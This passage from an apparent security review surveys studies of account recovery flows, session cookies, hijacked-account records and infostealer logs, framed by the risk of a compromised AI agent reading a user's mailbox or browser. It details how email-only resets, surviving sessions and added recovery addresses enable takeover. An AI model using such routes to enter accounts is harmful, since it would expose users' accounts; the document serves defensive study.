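Kraus and colleagues found only five of the 27 maps free of apparent weaknesses. They counted two of the seven loops as safe because the central account had two-factor login. This is reasonable if the attacker starts with a stolen password, but an agent with an open session in the central account is already past the second factor and could still read recovery messages for the other account in the loop. Only 15 of the 138 accounts had two-factor login.

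Eight maps ended in an account that the student could no longer open, and three in someone else's account. None ended in a school or work account, although staff can often restore these in person. Of the 23 students, 21 had set up recovery because their email provider prompted them to, which may explain why so few seem to have thought about where their recovery chain ended.

### Security and lockout

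A working recovery address helps an owner who has lost a password, but it also gives an intruder another way into the account. Büttner and Gruschka measured the risks of lockout and intrusion in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024). In January 2023 they surveyed 94 Google users and 91 Apple users, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Participants listed their devices, looked up their account settings and reported which device each login or recovery method depended on. The researchers then used scripts to turn the answers into graphs.

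Their security score has three levels. Passwords and PINs are low, text message codes and authenticator apps are medium, and physical security keys and smart cards are high. Two rules combine the levels:

- If a login needs several factors together, it gets the **maximum** of their scores, because an attacker has to obtain even the strongest one.
- If any one of several routes is enough, the account gets the **minimum** of their scores, because an attacker can choose the weakest.

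Suppose an account requires both a password, which scores low, and a security key, which scores high. The login scores max(low, high), which is high. If the owner adds a recovery mailbox that scores low, the account's overall score becomes min(high, low), which is low, the same as it would be without the security key.

The survey did not cover how people protected their recovery mailboxes, so Büttner and Gruschka assumed the worst case and scored them all low. This assumption strongly affected the results because 76 of the 94 Google users had a recovery email address. Most Google accounts scored low and none scored high, while most Apple accounts scored medium.

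The gap between the companies therefore comes partly from the method. Many of the Google accounts might have scored medium if the researchers had known that the recovery mailbox had a second factor. The Apple model had no recovery mailbox, and it left out recovery through customer service or a trusted contact, which are hard to score. However, 22 of the Google users logged in with only a password, so their accounts would have scored low whatever the researchers assumed about mailboxes. Apple also sets up a user's devices as second factors automatically, so some of the difference is probably real.

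The worst case is close to the truth for a compromised agent that can read the recovery mailbox, because the agent doesn't have to get past the mailbox's login. The low score is too pessimistic for an outsider who would first have to break into a well-protected mailbox.

The lockout score starts from the things an owner needs in order to use each method, such as a phone, a tablet or their own memory. Suppose someone can log in with a remembered password plus a code on either their tablet or their phone, and can recover the account with the phone alone. Written as a formula, the ways in are

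(memory AND (tablet OR phone)) OR phone

which simplifies to

(memory AND tablet) OR phone

The score estimates the smallest number of things the owner must lose before every route fails. Here it is 2, since losing the phone still leaves the password and tablet. To calculate it, the researchers give each item in the simplified formula a value of one divided by the number of times it appears. They then take the lowest value among items needed together and add the results for the alternative routes, so this example gives min(1, 1) + 1 = 2. An account with a score of 1 could become inaccessible after a single loss.

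| Result | Google (94 accounts) | Apple (91 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common security score | Low | Medium |
| Accounts with a high security score | 0 | 2 |
| Accounts at risk of lockout after one loss | 10 | 17 |
| Of these, accounts that depended on the main phone | 10 | 16 |

Büttner and Gruschka conclude that, for these users, having the phone is also enough to get into the account. This doesn't hold for one of the ten Google users, who needed both the phone and a remembered password. Losing the phone or forgetting the password would have locked this user out, but a thief with only the phone could not have got in.

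The two scores conflict. Adding a recovery method can never raise the security score, because an account's score is that of its least secure route. It also can't reduce the number of things the owner must lose before being locked out. Under the scoring rules, a Google account could get a high security score only if its owner used a security key as the second factor and turned off every recovery method, which would leave no way back in after losing the key.

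One participant interviewed by Hammann and colleagues lost a phone number after moving to another country and was locked out of two mailboxes for 30 days. Another changed phones and needed two months to get back into a gaming account that used an authenticator app. Lockouts like these make it hard to recommend simply removing recovery routes, even where the graph shows a backdoor. In many setups, it would be better to keep the route but move it to a mailbox that no agent can read, although none of these studies tested this.

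### What people miss about their own accounts

All 20 participants in Hammann and colleagues' study had an incomplete view of their account setup. In particular, they underestimated the importance of their mailboxes and devices. After seeing the graph, one participant remarked that "everything is almost accessible if they have your phone". Another was not very worried about a stranger getting into their email, because "there's nothing that I'm afraid they might read". But much of a mailbox's value to an intruder lies in the other accounts they can reset through it, rather than in the private messages it holds.

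Some people tried to keep their accounts separate, but this often did little to limit access. One participant had one mailbox for important things, another for university and a third for creative projects and social media, but two of the three gave access to each other, as described in the previous section.

People can also lose track of the apps they have let into an account. Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, asked 432 Google users what they remembered, and 52% recalled giving a third-party app access to their account. The researchers then had 214 of them install a browser extension that read the actual list of authorised apps. Of these, 67% had at least one authorised app, and 86% used their Google account to log in to at least one other service. The two groups differ, so the gap between 52% and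 67% only roughly indicates how much people forget.

Balash and colleagues found that nearly four in five participants rarely or never reviewed the permissions they had given apps on their Google accounts. Participants worried more about apps seeing personal information, such as an email address, than about apps having access to their mail, calendar or files. The researchers suggest that people may have trusted the apps because they trusted Google. After seeing their own permissions, 95% wanted a reminder to review them at least once a year.

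Unused accounts are even easier to forget. For *Too Many Zombies*, Bumiller, Delgado Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of 2,559 services and divided it among 120 Americans in 12 groups. Each participant marked the services where they had ever held an account and those where they still had an account they no longer used. The researchers scaled up each group's results to the full list and estimated that a typical person had held accounts at 134 services and still had about 53 unused accounts.

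These figures are approximate, because each group had only about ten people and accounts that participants had completely forgotten would not appear. But even a rough figure of 134 suggests that Hammann and colleagues' graphs, which had at most 59 vertices of all kinds, left out many accounts. In a second survey, of 100 people in May 2025, almost half said they actively used all their accounts. After Bumiller and colleagues showed all 100 a list of 86 services, 93 found at least one unused account.

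Owners could build a fuller inventory of their accounts from records they already have. *Automated Mining of User Account Access Graphs*, the ETH Zurich thesis, includes a working implementation that draws graphs from data exports and mail archives and connects to the existing tools for analysing them. Using these records would save much of the interviewer's work, and old registration messages could reveal accounts the owner would never mention. In Bumiller and colleagues' second survey, 82 of the 100 people said they would search their email for such messages to find forgotten accounts.

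A mail archive would still not show everything an agent can reach. It may show that an account exists without showing whether a browser is logged in to it, and it is unlikely to list the keys stored in a project folder. An owner would have to check for both separately.

### How well the findings apply to agents

The three studies that mapped people's accounts are small, and two relied mainly on students or young adults. Hammann and colleagues advertised theirs as a study of security risks, and 12 of the 20 participants had an interest in information security. People who care less about security may well have weaker setups. More than half of the students in Kraus and colleagues' study were studying computer science. The Google and Apple survey covered a wider range of ages, but fewer than 100 people for each company. The studies show that loops, dead ends and single points of failure occur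 in ordinary setups, but their samples are too small to estimate how common these are in the population.

Incomplete inventories make reach look smaller than it is, but treating every recovery mailbox as weak makes accounts look easier to enter than they are. The graphs also leave out the checks that services run when a login looks unusual. Google, for example, may ask for additional proof if someone logs in from an unfamiliar device. This could stop an outsider with a stolen password but would presumably do less against an agent working in the user's own browser.

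The data are also old. The interviews took place in 2020 and the Google and Apple survey in January 2023, shortly before Google began to support passkeys. In the survey, 68% of Google users had two-factor login, compared with less than 7% in a 2015 study, and Google had started to enrol users automatically in 2021. The 2020 results on how many people lacked a second factor may therefore be out of date. Open sessions and recovery links are less likely to have disappeared, since passkeys replace neither.

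A bigger gap is that these studies were done before people began connecting agents to their personal accounts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can work across a user's files, email, calendar and other accounts, and needs credentials for those services. In graph terms, installing such an agent adds a vertex with arrows to many accounts. The three mapping studies also focused on logins and recovery and did not cover API keys in project folders, which a coding agent is especially likely to find.

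Newer user research has mostly looked at how people give agents permission. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that few let users edit or revoke permissions already granted, although most of the five commercial agents it examined did. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a follow-up survey, found that software practitioners often understood agents mainly through what they could see. How closely they watched an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how tired or short of time they were. Stored tokens and recovery links are mostly out of sight, so people who rely on what they can see could easily overlook them.

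## Audits of recovery flows and login sessions

An intruder can use a recovery link or an open session only if the service accepts it. Users can rarely tell in advance what a service will accept, so researchers have opened their own accounts, pretended to forget the password, and recorded what the service required to let them back in. They have also copied their own cookies and left old sessions open to see whether services still accepted them.

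### Recovery through a mailbox or a phone

Li, Wang and Sun, in *Email as a Master Key* (2018), examined the 500 most visited websites by hand. They could open an account at 245, and 239 of those had a recovery flow. Most of the other 255 shared accounts with a site already on the list, had no logins, used a language the researchers could not work in, or required a local phone number or an existing membership. Most online banks were in the last group.

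At 213 of the 239 sites, or 89%, access to the registered mailbox was enough to reset the password. A phone was enough at 40 sites, and answers to security questions were enough at 11. Only about one site in twenty required two or more proofs of identity on every recovery route.

None of the six financial sites in the sample let someone reset a password with access to the mailbox alone. The 11 email providers all lacked a recovery method that combined two proofs of identity, even though a mailbox can give access to many other accounts.

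Li, Chen and colleagues rechecked the 239 sites in April 2019. *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications* reports that 198 had not changed their recovery flows. Of the 41 that had, five had gone offline or dropped logins, 19 had added recovery methods and six had removed some. Fewer sites than before accepted security questions alone, but more accepted email alone. The added methods did not limit which accounts someone with access to a mailbox could recover.

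More recently, Wang and colleagues tested 50 major sites in shopping, social media, entertainment, finance, travel and email between August and October 2024. One researcher went through the login and reset flows at each site, and another repeated the work independently. Access to the user's mailbox alone was enough to get into 44 of the 49 sites that allowed single-factor login. Only eight of these would log the user in directly with an emailed code or link. At the other 36, an intruder would have to reset the password by email and then log in with the new one. Access to a phone that receives the user's text messages was enough at 31 of the 49.

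The share of sites where access to a user's mailbox was enough to get into the account was therefore almost the same as in 2017, when Li and colleagues collected their first data. The samples differ too much to show a trend, but nothing suggests that the problem has gone away. Fifteen of the 49 sites accepted a passkey, but none relied on passkeys alone, so an intruder could still use the password and its reset flow.

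Results for phone numbers varied more. For *SMS Goes Nuclear*, researchers set up test accounts on 201 popular services and recorded each way to log in or reset a password. Anyone who knew the phone number and received the text message could log in or reset the password at about 74% of the websites and 76% of the mobile apps. Li and colleagues found that only 17% of sites would reset a password by phone alone. Differences in samples and methods probably explain much of the gap, since *SMS Goes Nuclear* counts logins as well as resets and several of the services it discusses are Chinese.

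Some services demanded different proofs of identity on their website and in their app, which let an intruder choose the easier one. Others asked for personal details as well as the code, but those details were often visible elsewhere. Once logged in, the researchers could see the user's real name at about half of the websites and three quarters of the apps. They could see all or part of a national identity number at 12% of the websites and 41% of the apps. When they included routes through other accounts, only about 4% of the websites and 2% of the apps remained out of reach. They warned that some services had changed before publication, so these figures describe the period before 2021.

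An agent that reads a user's email already sees what it needs to recover accounts by email. To recover accounts by phone, it would also need to see text messages, for instance on a computer that displays messages from the user's phone.

### Recovery when a second factor is on

Wang and colleagues also tested password recovery with two-factor login turned on. Of their 50 sites, 33 offered it, and only one required it when the user opened the account. The researchers turned it on at all 33 and repeated the password reset. Eighteen sites still reset the password for someone with access only to the mailbox. Twelve asked for two proofs of identity, and three accepted a single proof of another kind, such as a text message.

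| Services tested | Mailbox alone was enough | Phone alone was enough | Always asked for two or more proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 239 websites in 2017, to reset the password | 213 | 40 | About 12 |
| 201 services before 2021, to get in | Not reported | About 74% of websites, 76% of apps | Not reported |
| 49 websites in 2024 with no second factor, to get in | 44 | 31 | 1, for recovery |
| 33 websites in 2024 with a second factor on, to reset the password | 18 | 11 | 12 |

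A reset password does not by itself open an account that has a second factor, because the next login asks for that factor too. The account stays closed unless the intruder can also obtain the second factor. Wang and colleagues use simple logic to find the cases where this protection disappears. Write P for the password, S for a text message code and X for access to the account. Suppose the site has these rules:

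- P and S together give X.
- S alone gives P, through the password reset.

Someone with S can obtain P and then use both to obtain X, so the two rules reduce to "S gives X" and the account has only one factor in practice. The same happens with email if a site sends both the reset link and the second-factor code to the mailbox. Twelve of the 33 sites accepted an emailed code as a second factor. A user who picks that option at a site with email-only resets has no protection against an agent that reads the mailbox.

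Users can also lose their second factor, so services need a way to let them back in. Wang and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which Amft and others simulated this kind of lockout on 71 live accounts and recovered 52% of them using only the registered email address. Amft's team also examined the help pages of 1,303 sites that offered two-factor login and found them unreliable about recovery, so users cannot count on them to learn a site's rules beforehand.

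Rao, Sonkeri and colleagues (2025) presented *Lost & Found*, a broader audit of 22 popular sites that supported two-factor login, at the Black Hat security conference. They tried to recover accounts in different states, such as with an unverified recovery address or with a second factor on, and compared a device that the site already trusted with a new one. Every site had at least one of 15 kinds of weakness. The presentation does not include the number of sites with each kind, so it is unclear how common each one is.

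Several weaknesses in recovery flows would matter for a compromised agent. Some flows skipped the second factor on a trusted device, and an agent on the user's own computer would be running on one. Others let the user back in without choosing a new password, so an intruder could recover the account while the owner kept logging in with the old password and noticed nothing. Some recovery codes or links stayed valid for a week, and others until somebody used them, so an agent searching through old mail could find one that still works.

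### Checks that depend on who is asking

During account recovery, a service can also compare details such as the browser and network address with the user's history, and ask for more proof of identity if they look unfamiliar. In *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?*, Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) tested five services already known to check logins this way, and found that three also adjusted their recovery flow based on such details.

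Google made the largest changes. The researchers tested it with four accounts between October 2021 and March 2022. If the user had a phone signed in to the account and used a familiar browser and network, tapping a button on the phone was enough. From an unfamiliar browser and network, the user also had to pick the number on the phone that matched one on the recovery page. Google also asked for an old password, but skipping that question did not change the steps that followed.

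The difference was greater when the account used text messages as a second factor. A user without access to the account's mailbox could still recover the account from a familiar browser by confirming the phone and registering a new email address. Google then waited 48 hours before sending the reset link and notified the owner during that time so that they could stop the process. Google did not offer this route from an unfamiliar browser.

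The researchers tested the other four services in December 2022 and early 2023. They logged in to each test account more than 20 times to build up a history, then attempted recovery both normally and through Tor, a network that hides the user's location. The only extra step they encountered was a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs. One service consistently showed it to users who looked suspicious, and another showed it for only one of the accounts. A CAPTCHA slows down mass attacks but doesn't verify that the user owns the account.

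Presumably, an agent working in the user's own browser would get the easier version of these flows, while an outsider with only a leaked code would get the harder one. The study did not include agents, and the rules may well have changed since. Google's recovery steps sometimes differed from one day to the next even when the researchers changed nothing.

### From a permitted route to a takeover

Most of these counts describe what a service's rules permit. Someone who resets a password may still fail to get in, and Li and colleagues tried to estimate how often. Of the 213 sites that reset passwords by email alone, they excluded 12 where an intruder would also need a username that neither the email address nor the recovery messages revealed, which left 201.

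They then looked for sites that react to unusual logins. For a week they logged in once a day from the same computer. Three weeks later they logged in from what appeared to be another country, using a different browser and operating system. Only 14 of the 239 sites blocked them or asked for further proof. Excluding these sites brought the total down to 194, or 81% of the sample.

This estimate counts websites and assumes that the victim has an account at each one and has not turned on a second factor. Thirty-five of the sites offered a second factor, but Li and colleagues counted them as vulnerable because it was off by default and few people used it at the time. Two-factor login is much more common now, so the estimate is a less reliable guide to today's accounts. Wang and colleagues did not analyze checks for unusual logins, because outsiders usually cannot see how these work. Their figure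 of 44 out of 49 therefore reflects only the rules, and the share of real attempts that succeed could be much lower.

A real attempt can also fail if the code expires before anyone uses it, or if the owner sees an unexpected reset message and reacts. The researchers used their own accounts for ethical reasons, so there was no unsuspecting owner to react.

However, some of the obstacles Li and colleagues counted would be smaller for an agent. They assumed an intruder who doesn't try to find usernames, but an agent with years of mail could probably find many of them in old messages. Its activity in the user's browser would also look less unusual than a login from another country. The total for such an agent could be closer to 213 than to 194, though 194 may be too high for an outsider who has only a forwarded code.

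### What an open session allows

An intruder can use single sign-on to get into other accounts without a recovery flow. In *O Single Sign-Off, Where Art Thou?*, Ghasemisharif, Ramesh and colleagues (2018) scanned the million most popular websites and found that 6.3% supported single sign-on. They then tested 95 major websites and mobile apps by hand.

The single sign-on standard lets a service request that users log in to the identity provider again before entering. Only two of the 95 services did this every time. At the other 93, someone with a copied cookie from the identity provider could enter the victim's account without knowing a password. The intruder could also open accounts in the victim's name at services the victim had not yet joined, then wait for the victim to start using them.

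The researchers showed that an attacker could realistically copy such a cookie. A browser built into Facebook's iPhone app sent some requests containing session cookies without encryption. Using their own accounts, the researchers replayed three values from the cookies on another device and gained the same control as someone with the password. The new session did not appear in Facebook's list of active sessions. Over four months, staff at the researchers' university counted 5,729 different exposed cookies on the campus wireless network, without passing on any information that identified users. After the researchers reported the problem, Facebook fixed it and the number of exposed cookies fell sharply, although some people continued to use old versions of the app.

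That fix closed one way of copying the cookie but did not change what the other services accepted. An agent or malware that can read a browser's stored cookies does not need an unencrypted network to copy them. The counts for the 95 services date from 2018 and may have changed.

An email address can also connect accounts after its owner has given it up. Liu, Gao and Wang (2021) studied this on 100 popular websites. If an address passes to a new person, they may be able to use single sign-on to enter the previous holder's accounts. The new holder needs no stolen credential, so a second factor that only protects password recovery does not help.

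Li and colleagues also examined what an intruder could do once logged in, using accounts at 17 popular sites. All 17 displayed some private information, such as a phone number, date of birth or address. Buying goods was harder. Of the four shops in the study, two asked for the payment card's security code before accepting an order, and a third asked for the full payment details again if the delivery address was new. The fourth accepted a new delivery address without a further check. These results are from 2017, but they show how much the harm from the same kind of access can vary between similar services.

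Sites also protected security settings unevenly. Rao and colleagues found that some sites required a new login to change the second factor but not to change a recovery method. On those sites, an agent that can click in a logged-in browser, or anyone who holds the session cookie, could add a recovery address without further proof of identity.

### Whether a reset ends old sessions

A password reset removes an intruder only if the service also ends open sessions and drops any login methods the intruder has added.

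*Pre-hijacked accounts* (2022) describes tests at 75 of the 150 most popular websites. In the scenario tested, an attacker opens an account with someone else's email address before that person has joined the service. When the person later tries to sign up, the service reports that the account already exists, and the person resets the password to take it over. The researchers played both roles and checked whether the attacker could still get in after the reset.

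| What could survive the password reset | Services affected | Services tested for it |
|---|---|---|
| A session that the attacker had left open | 19 | 74 |
| A login or recovery method that the attacker had added | 12 | 49 |
| A change of email address that the attacker had started but not confirmed | 11 | 72 |

At least 35 of the 75 services had one or more weaknesses, counting two other problems that arose when services merged accounts. The scenario starts before the victim has an account, but these three tests also apply to ordinary intrusions. If a service leaves old sessions open after a password reset, someone with a copied cookie probably keeps access too. The results for added login methods support the warning from the graph models that an intruder's own recovery address can remain on the account after a password change.

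The researchers reported all 56 weaknesses to the 35 services. LinkedIn had let users end other sessions when they changed their password, but had left the option unticked. After the report, it began ending those sessions by default. It also told the researchers that users who haven't logged in recently must log in again before changing their email address. Zoom fixed the two problems reported to it. One company classified the reports as not applicable, and another replied that users were responsible for checking their profiles for unfamiliar contact details.

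*Pre-hijacked accounts* does not include a second round of tests, so the number of services that still have these weaknesses is unknown. In 2025, Rao and colleagues again found popular sites where existing sessions stayed active after account recovery.

Single sign-on makes it even harder to remove an intruder. Ghasemisharif and colleagues found that 89.5% of the 95 services they studied gave users no way to end active sessions. At 74.7%, a victim could not shut out an intruder who had used the researchers' methods. Changing the password at the identity provider did not remove the intruder, because each service had already opened its own session. The researchers proposed a "single sign-off", which would let a user revoke access and end the sessions at every connected service with one request.

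### What services tell victims to do

After a takeover, many people will look for instructions on the service's website. *A Transcontinental Analysis of Account Remediation Protocols of Popular Websites* (Markert, Adhikari and Das, 2023) examined the instructions on 158 sites, chosen from the 50 most popular in each of 30 countries. It used an updated version of a checklist from an earlier study of 57 American websites. That study had divided the process of dealing with a compromise into five phases, from discovering it to preventing the next one, and had found that the sites' advice was often incomplete.

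They sorted the countries into ten groups by continent and by a cybersecurity ranking. For each piece of advice, the table shows the lowest and highest shares of sites offering it among the groups.

| Advice | Share of popular sites that gave it |
|---|---|
| Reset the password | 88–92% |
| Check the account's settings | 57–71% |
| Remove access for third-party apps | 47–60% |
| Review active sessions | 38–48% |
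| Sign out of unknown sessions | 28–43% |
| Sign out everywhere | 19–29% |
| Check or change related accounts | 17–26% |

The advice covers stolen passwords much more completely than stolen sessions or tokens. Someone whose agent has leaked a cookie could follow the most common instruction and leave the intruder logged in. The low figure for related accounts is also a concern, because the service where a victim first notices a problem may be several steps away from the one where the intruder started.

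These percentages measure how many sites gave the advice, which can differ from how many offered the protection. A site that ends every session automatically after a reset has less reason to tell users to sign out. Five people divided the sites among themselves, and the team rechecked only a random tenth of the sites, so small differences between the figures mean little. The gap between about 90% and less than 30% is too large for inconsistent reviewing to explain.

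Even a victim who follows complete advice may fail by starting with the wrong account. Rao and colleagues describe an "arms race" in which the owner and an intruder both control the recovery method. They take turns resetting the password until one of them changes the recovery settings and locks the other out. An owner who suspects that an agent has leaked reset messages should therefore first disconnect the agent from the mailbox, then secure the mailbox, and then secure the accounts that recover through it.

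## Records of real account hijackings

Audits show which accounts an intruder could open, but researchers test only accounts they own. To learn what real intruders do, researchers have studied an email provider's records of hijacked accounts, deliberately leaked the passwords of decoy accounts, and examined the data that criminals sell to each other.

### Inside a stolen mailbox

*Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014) studied manual hijackings, in which a person logs in and looks around, of Google accounts between 2011 and 2014. It excluded government spying, intruders who knew the victim, and botnets, which are networks of infected computers that can send spam from huge numbers of accounts. In 2012 and 2013, Google saw about nine manual hijackings per million active users per day, or about 0.3% of users in a year if each hijacking hit a different person.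 The count includes cases that Google detected before the hijacker had fully exploited the account.

Most of these hijackers seem to have got their passwords by phishing, which uses fake messages or login pages to trick people into handing them over. To measure how quickly hijackers acted, the researchers entered 200 fake Google logins into 200 phishing pages. Hijackers tried 20% of the logins within 30 minutes and half within seven hours, so an owner who learns of a leak the next morning may be too late to keep them out.

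Once inside, hijackers took three minutes on average to decide whether an account was worth exploiting. They mostly searched the mailbox, although 16% also opened the starred messages and 11% opened the drafts. They abandoned accounts that did not look valuable enough and spent another 15 to 20 minutes on the promising ones.

In January 2014, Bursztein and colleagues recorded what hijackers searched for. The most common financial terms made up about 55% of searches, and the most common terms for passwords and other online accounts only about 2%. The 2% figure probably understates hijackers' interest in linked accounts. The researchers think few hijackers searched for passwords because most services send a reset link instead of the password itself. A hijacker who wanted to get into the victim's shop account could request a reset without searching for anything, and the study did not count reset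 messages.

The most common abuse Google could observe was fraud against the victim's contacts. The researchers read 200 messages that hijacked accounts had sent and users had reported as spam. About 65% were scams, typically asking for money with a false story about an emergency, and the other 35% were phishing.

The researchers also followed 3,000 contacts of hijacked users and 3,000 random active users for 60 days. The contacts suffered 36 times as many manual hijackings as the random users. Part of the difference may arise because people who know each other often use the same email systems and may receive the same phishing messages independently. Even so, it is the study's strongest sign that hijackings spread between accounts. An account access graph would not show this spread, because it happens through the contact's trust in messages from the victim's mailbox and not through anything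 stored there.

### How the source of a password changed the odds

Someone with a stolen password still has to get past the service's login checks. In *Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?* (2017), Thomas, Li and colleagues measured how the chance of a takeover depended on where the password came from. Between March 2016 and March 2017, they collected passwords from three sources: breaches of other online services, phishing pages, and keyloggers, which are malware that records what people type. They checked which passwords matched the victim's current Google password, and compared how often those accounts were hijacked with the rate for a random sample of Google accounts.

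| Source of the password | Google users found | Share whose password matched | Odds of hijacking if it matched, relative to a random user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of another service | 751 million | 6.9% | 11.6 times |
| Phishing page | 2.3 million | 24.8% | 463.4 times |
| Keylogger | 1,616 | 11.9% | 38.5 times |

The odds are the chance that someone was hijacked divided by the chance that they were not. With an odds ratio of 463, a phishing victim's chance of being hijacked still depends on the rate for random users, which the paper does not give. If that rate were one in 10,000, about 4% of these victims would have lost their accounts, and if it were one in 1,000, about 32% would have. The keylogger result is also uncertain because it is based on only 192 people with a matching password.

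Thomas and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the information thieves collected along with the password, which could help them pass Google's checks for unusual logins. About 83% of the phishing kits in the study recorded the victim's location, and some also collected phone numbers or answers to security questions. Breaches exposed a location for only 3.8% of victims.

However, this does not explain why keyloggers led to fewer takeovers than phishing, since about 74% of keyloggers recorded a location and they collected device details much more often than phishing kits did. Phishing kits more often collected phone numbers and security answers, and phishers may also have been more interested in email accounts.

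An agent with access to a mailbox or a whole computer could leak much of this context together with the password. Whoever received it would be more like a phisher than like someone who bought an old list of passwords. The study did not measure takeovers with stolen session cookies, which may bypass the login checks.

### Lockouts and recovery

Hijackers need time to make money from an account, so many try to keep the owner out. Bursztein and colleagues compared 600 hijackings from October 2011 with 575 from November 2012. Hijackers changed the recovery options in 60% of the 2011 cases and 21% of the 2012 cases. When they changed the password, they also deleted the owner's mail in bulk 46% of the time in 2011 and 1.6% of the time in 2012. Between the two samples, Google began letting owners restore deleted mail and settings, which made these tactics less useful. Bursztein and colleagues do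 not report how often hijackers changed the password.

Some hijackers preferred to stay unnoticed while the owner kept using the account. In the 2012 sample, hijackers had created a forwarding rule in 15% of accounts and changed the reply address in 26%, which diverts replies to a mailbox they control. A forwarding rule could also pass on later reset messages from other services, so the owner's other accounts may remain exposed if the owner changes only the password.

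Recovery worked well for owners who had set it up. About 81% of attempts by text message and 75% by email succeeded, compared with 14% of attempts using security questions or manual review. Email recovery sometimes failed because the owner had mistyped the recovery address. Google estimated that email providers had recycled 7% of its users' recovery addresses, so a stranger could register them.

Recovery times differ widely between the two Google studies. In a sample of 5,000 accounts that owners recovered in November 2012, half were back within 13 hours of Google detecting the hijacking. Thomas and colleagues found that the median user took 168 days, and only about 70% of users recovered their accounts. They attribute the delay partly to owners who did not know about the hijacking and had no recovery phone or address where Google could reach them. The intruder did not have access for all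 of that time, because Google disabled the account and ended its sessions when it detected the hijacking.

Only 2% of the users who recovered their accounts were hijacked again within the same year. Thomas and colleagues infer that resetting the password may be enough to prevent another hijacking. It may not be enough on other services, since audits have found many that leave old sessions open after a reset. Only about 3% of the users turned on a second factor after recovering their accounts.

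### Decoy accounts

Email providers rarely publish data on hijacked accounts, so outside researchers have created accounts for criminals to break into. Onaolapo, Mariconti and Stringhini (2016), in *What Happens After You Are Pwnd*, set up 100 Gmail accounts for imaginary employees and filled each with 200 to 300 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, with the names and dates changed. They posted the passwords for 50 accounts on public text-sharing sites and 30 on criminal forums, and exposed the other 20 to password-stealing malware. Hidden scripts reported what visitors did over about seven months.

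Onaolapo, Leontiadis and colleagues, in *SocialHEISTing* (2021), ran a similar experiment with 1,008 Facebook test accounts, which Facebook keeps separate from real users. They connected the accounts to each other as friends. In June 2018 they posted the passwords for 672 of the accounts on public text-sharing sites, and they recorded activity until December. Because of technical problems, they could study only 619 of the leaked accounts.

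| | Gmail decoys | Facebook decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked accounts studied | 100 | 619 |
| Accounts that somebody entered | 90 | 284 |
| Separate accesses | 326 | 322 |
| Logged in and did nothing else that the researchers could see | 224 accesses | 518 of 1,159 actions |
| Searched for information | 82 accesses | 342 actions |
| Sent messages or posts | Visitors to 8 accounts | 127 actions |
| Changed the password (or, on Facebook, the email address) | 36 accesses | 29 actions |

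The Gmail figures count visits, and one visit can fall into several groups. The Facebook figures count actions, so the two columns cannot be compared row by row. But in both experiments, visitors searched for information much more often than they locked out the owner.

Behaviour also depended on how the visitor had obtained the password. None of the people who entered Gmail accounts using passwords leaked through malware changed a password or sent spam. They made 57 visits, all but one through the location-hiding network Tor. Visits jumped about 30 days and 100 days after the leak, which may mean that the original thief sold the passwords. An owner who checks for strange activity only during the first week could easily miss these intruders.

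Decoys can distort the results in both directions. Google had turned off its checks for suspicious logins on the Gmail accounts, and the researchers say it would otherwise have blocked most of the visits. The share of accounts that people entered is therefore much too high to use as an estimate for real accounts. But a skilled criminal who recognises a decoy may leave without doing anything. Visitors to four of the Facebook accounts wrote that the accounts were fake, and others may have noticed without commenting.

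Where the passwords were leaked also matters, because public sites attract casual visitors and neither experiment used the closed forums where experienced criminals trade. Visitors also behaved differently depending on the apparent owner. On Facebook, they sent more messages from teenagers' accounts and changed friend lists more often in adults' accounts. A decoy resembling a software developer's account, with cloud keys and code repositories, might produce quite different behaviour.

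### What criminals get from an infected computer

Infostealers are malware that copies saved passwords, cookies and tokens from a computer. The data taken from one infected machine is called a log. *Tracking What Works* (Ruellan, 2026) reports that criminals have shared more than 110 million logs over the past five years. Ruellan, a researcher at the security company Flare, analysed 53,896 logs from the summer of 2025. Victims had typically installed the malware themselves, thinking it was something like pirated software or a game tool. The logs included browsing history and a list of the computer's files, so they resemble what an agent with access to the whole machine might leak.

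A typical log contains well over a thousand cookies. *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (2020) examined victims' profiles for sale on one criminal market and found an average of about 1,720 cookies per profile, with a maximum of more than 125,000. The company AdEx quotes a 2025 figure from the security company SpyCloud of 1,861 cookies per infected device. Cookie counts are a poor guide to how many accounts a thief could enter, because websites also use cookies to remember settings and track visitors.

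Many of the copied tokens have also expired by the time other people see them. Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* describes an infostealer data set released on 2 August 2026. Okta, which sells login systems, found 44,791 tokens in a common format and another 2,937 encrypted ones related to logins. Of these, 1,843 (about 4%) had not expired when the data set was released. The share among login tokens was probably higher, because many of the tokens had nothing to do with logging in.

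A token that has not expired may still fail because the service has revoked it, and a token that had expired by August may have worked for the original thief. Someone who receives tokens directly from a compromised agent would get them fresh, so the share that works could be much higher than in a data set that has circulated for weeks.

Security vendors' larger counts are harder to interpret. NordVPN, which sells privacy software, based one count on Telegram channels where criminals advertise stolen data, according to Electronics Media's *From 54 billion to 94 billion stolen cookies*. The company collected the data during one week in April 2025. CyberInsider's *93 billion cookies for sale* reports that 15.6 billion of the 93.7 billion cookies, about 17%, were still active. TechRadar's *Billions of stolen cookies are still for sale on the internet* gives rates of only 6% to 7% for three malware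 families that account for about 61 billion of them. CyberInsider gives 83% for another family, which had collected 1.4 billion. If all these figures are right, about a third of the remaining cookies were active. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which malware a sample includes, and perhaps on how recently that malware ran.

NordVPN's *Cookies* gives a newer total of 52.4 billion stolen cookies in one year and notes that this is not a count of victims. At about 1,800 cookies per log, that would be roughly 29 million logs. Flare's *2026 State of Enterprise Infostealer Identity Exposure* (2026) counted 18.7 million logs between January and November 2025, while AdEx repeats an estimate of 4.3 million infected devices for 2024. These totals indicate scale only roughly, because they cover different periods and criminals may share the same data more than once.

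An attacker's reach depends more on what a log contains than on its size. Flare reports that the share of logs containing logins for companies' identity providers rose from about 6% in January 2024 to nearly 14% in November 2025. One such login may open many services through single sign-on. This figure also comes from a vendor, and it does not measure how many of the logins still worked or how many required a second factor.

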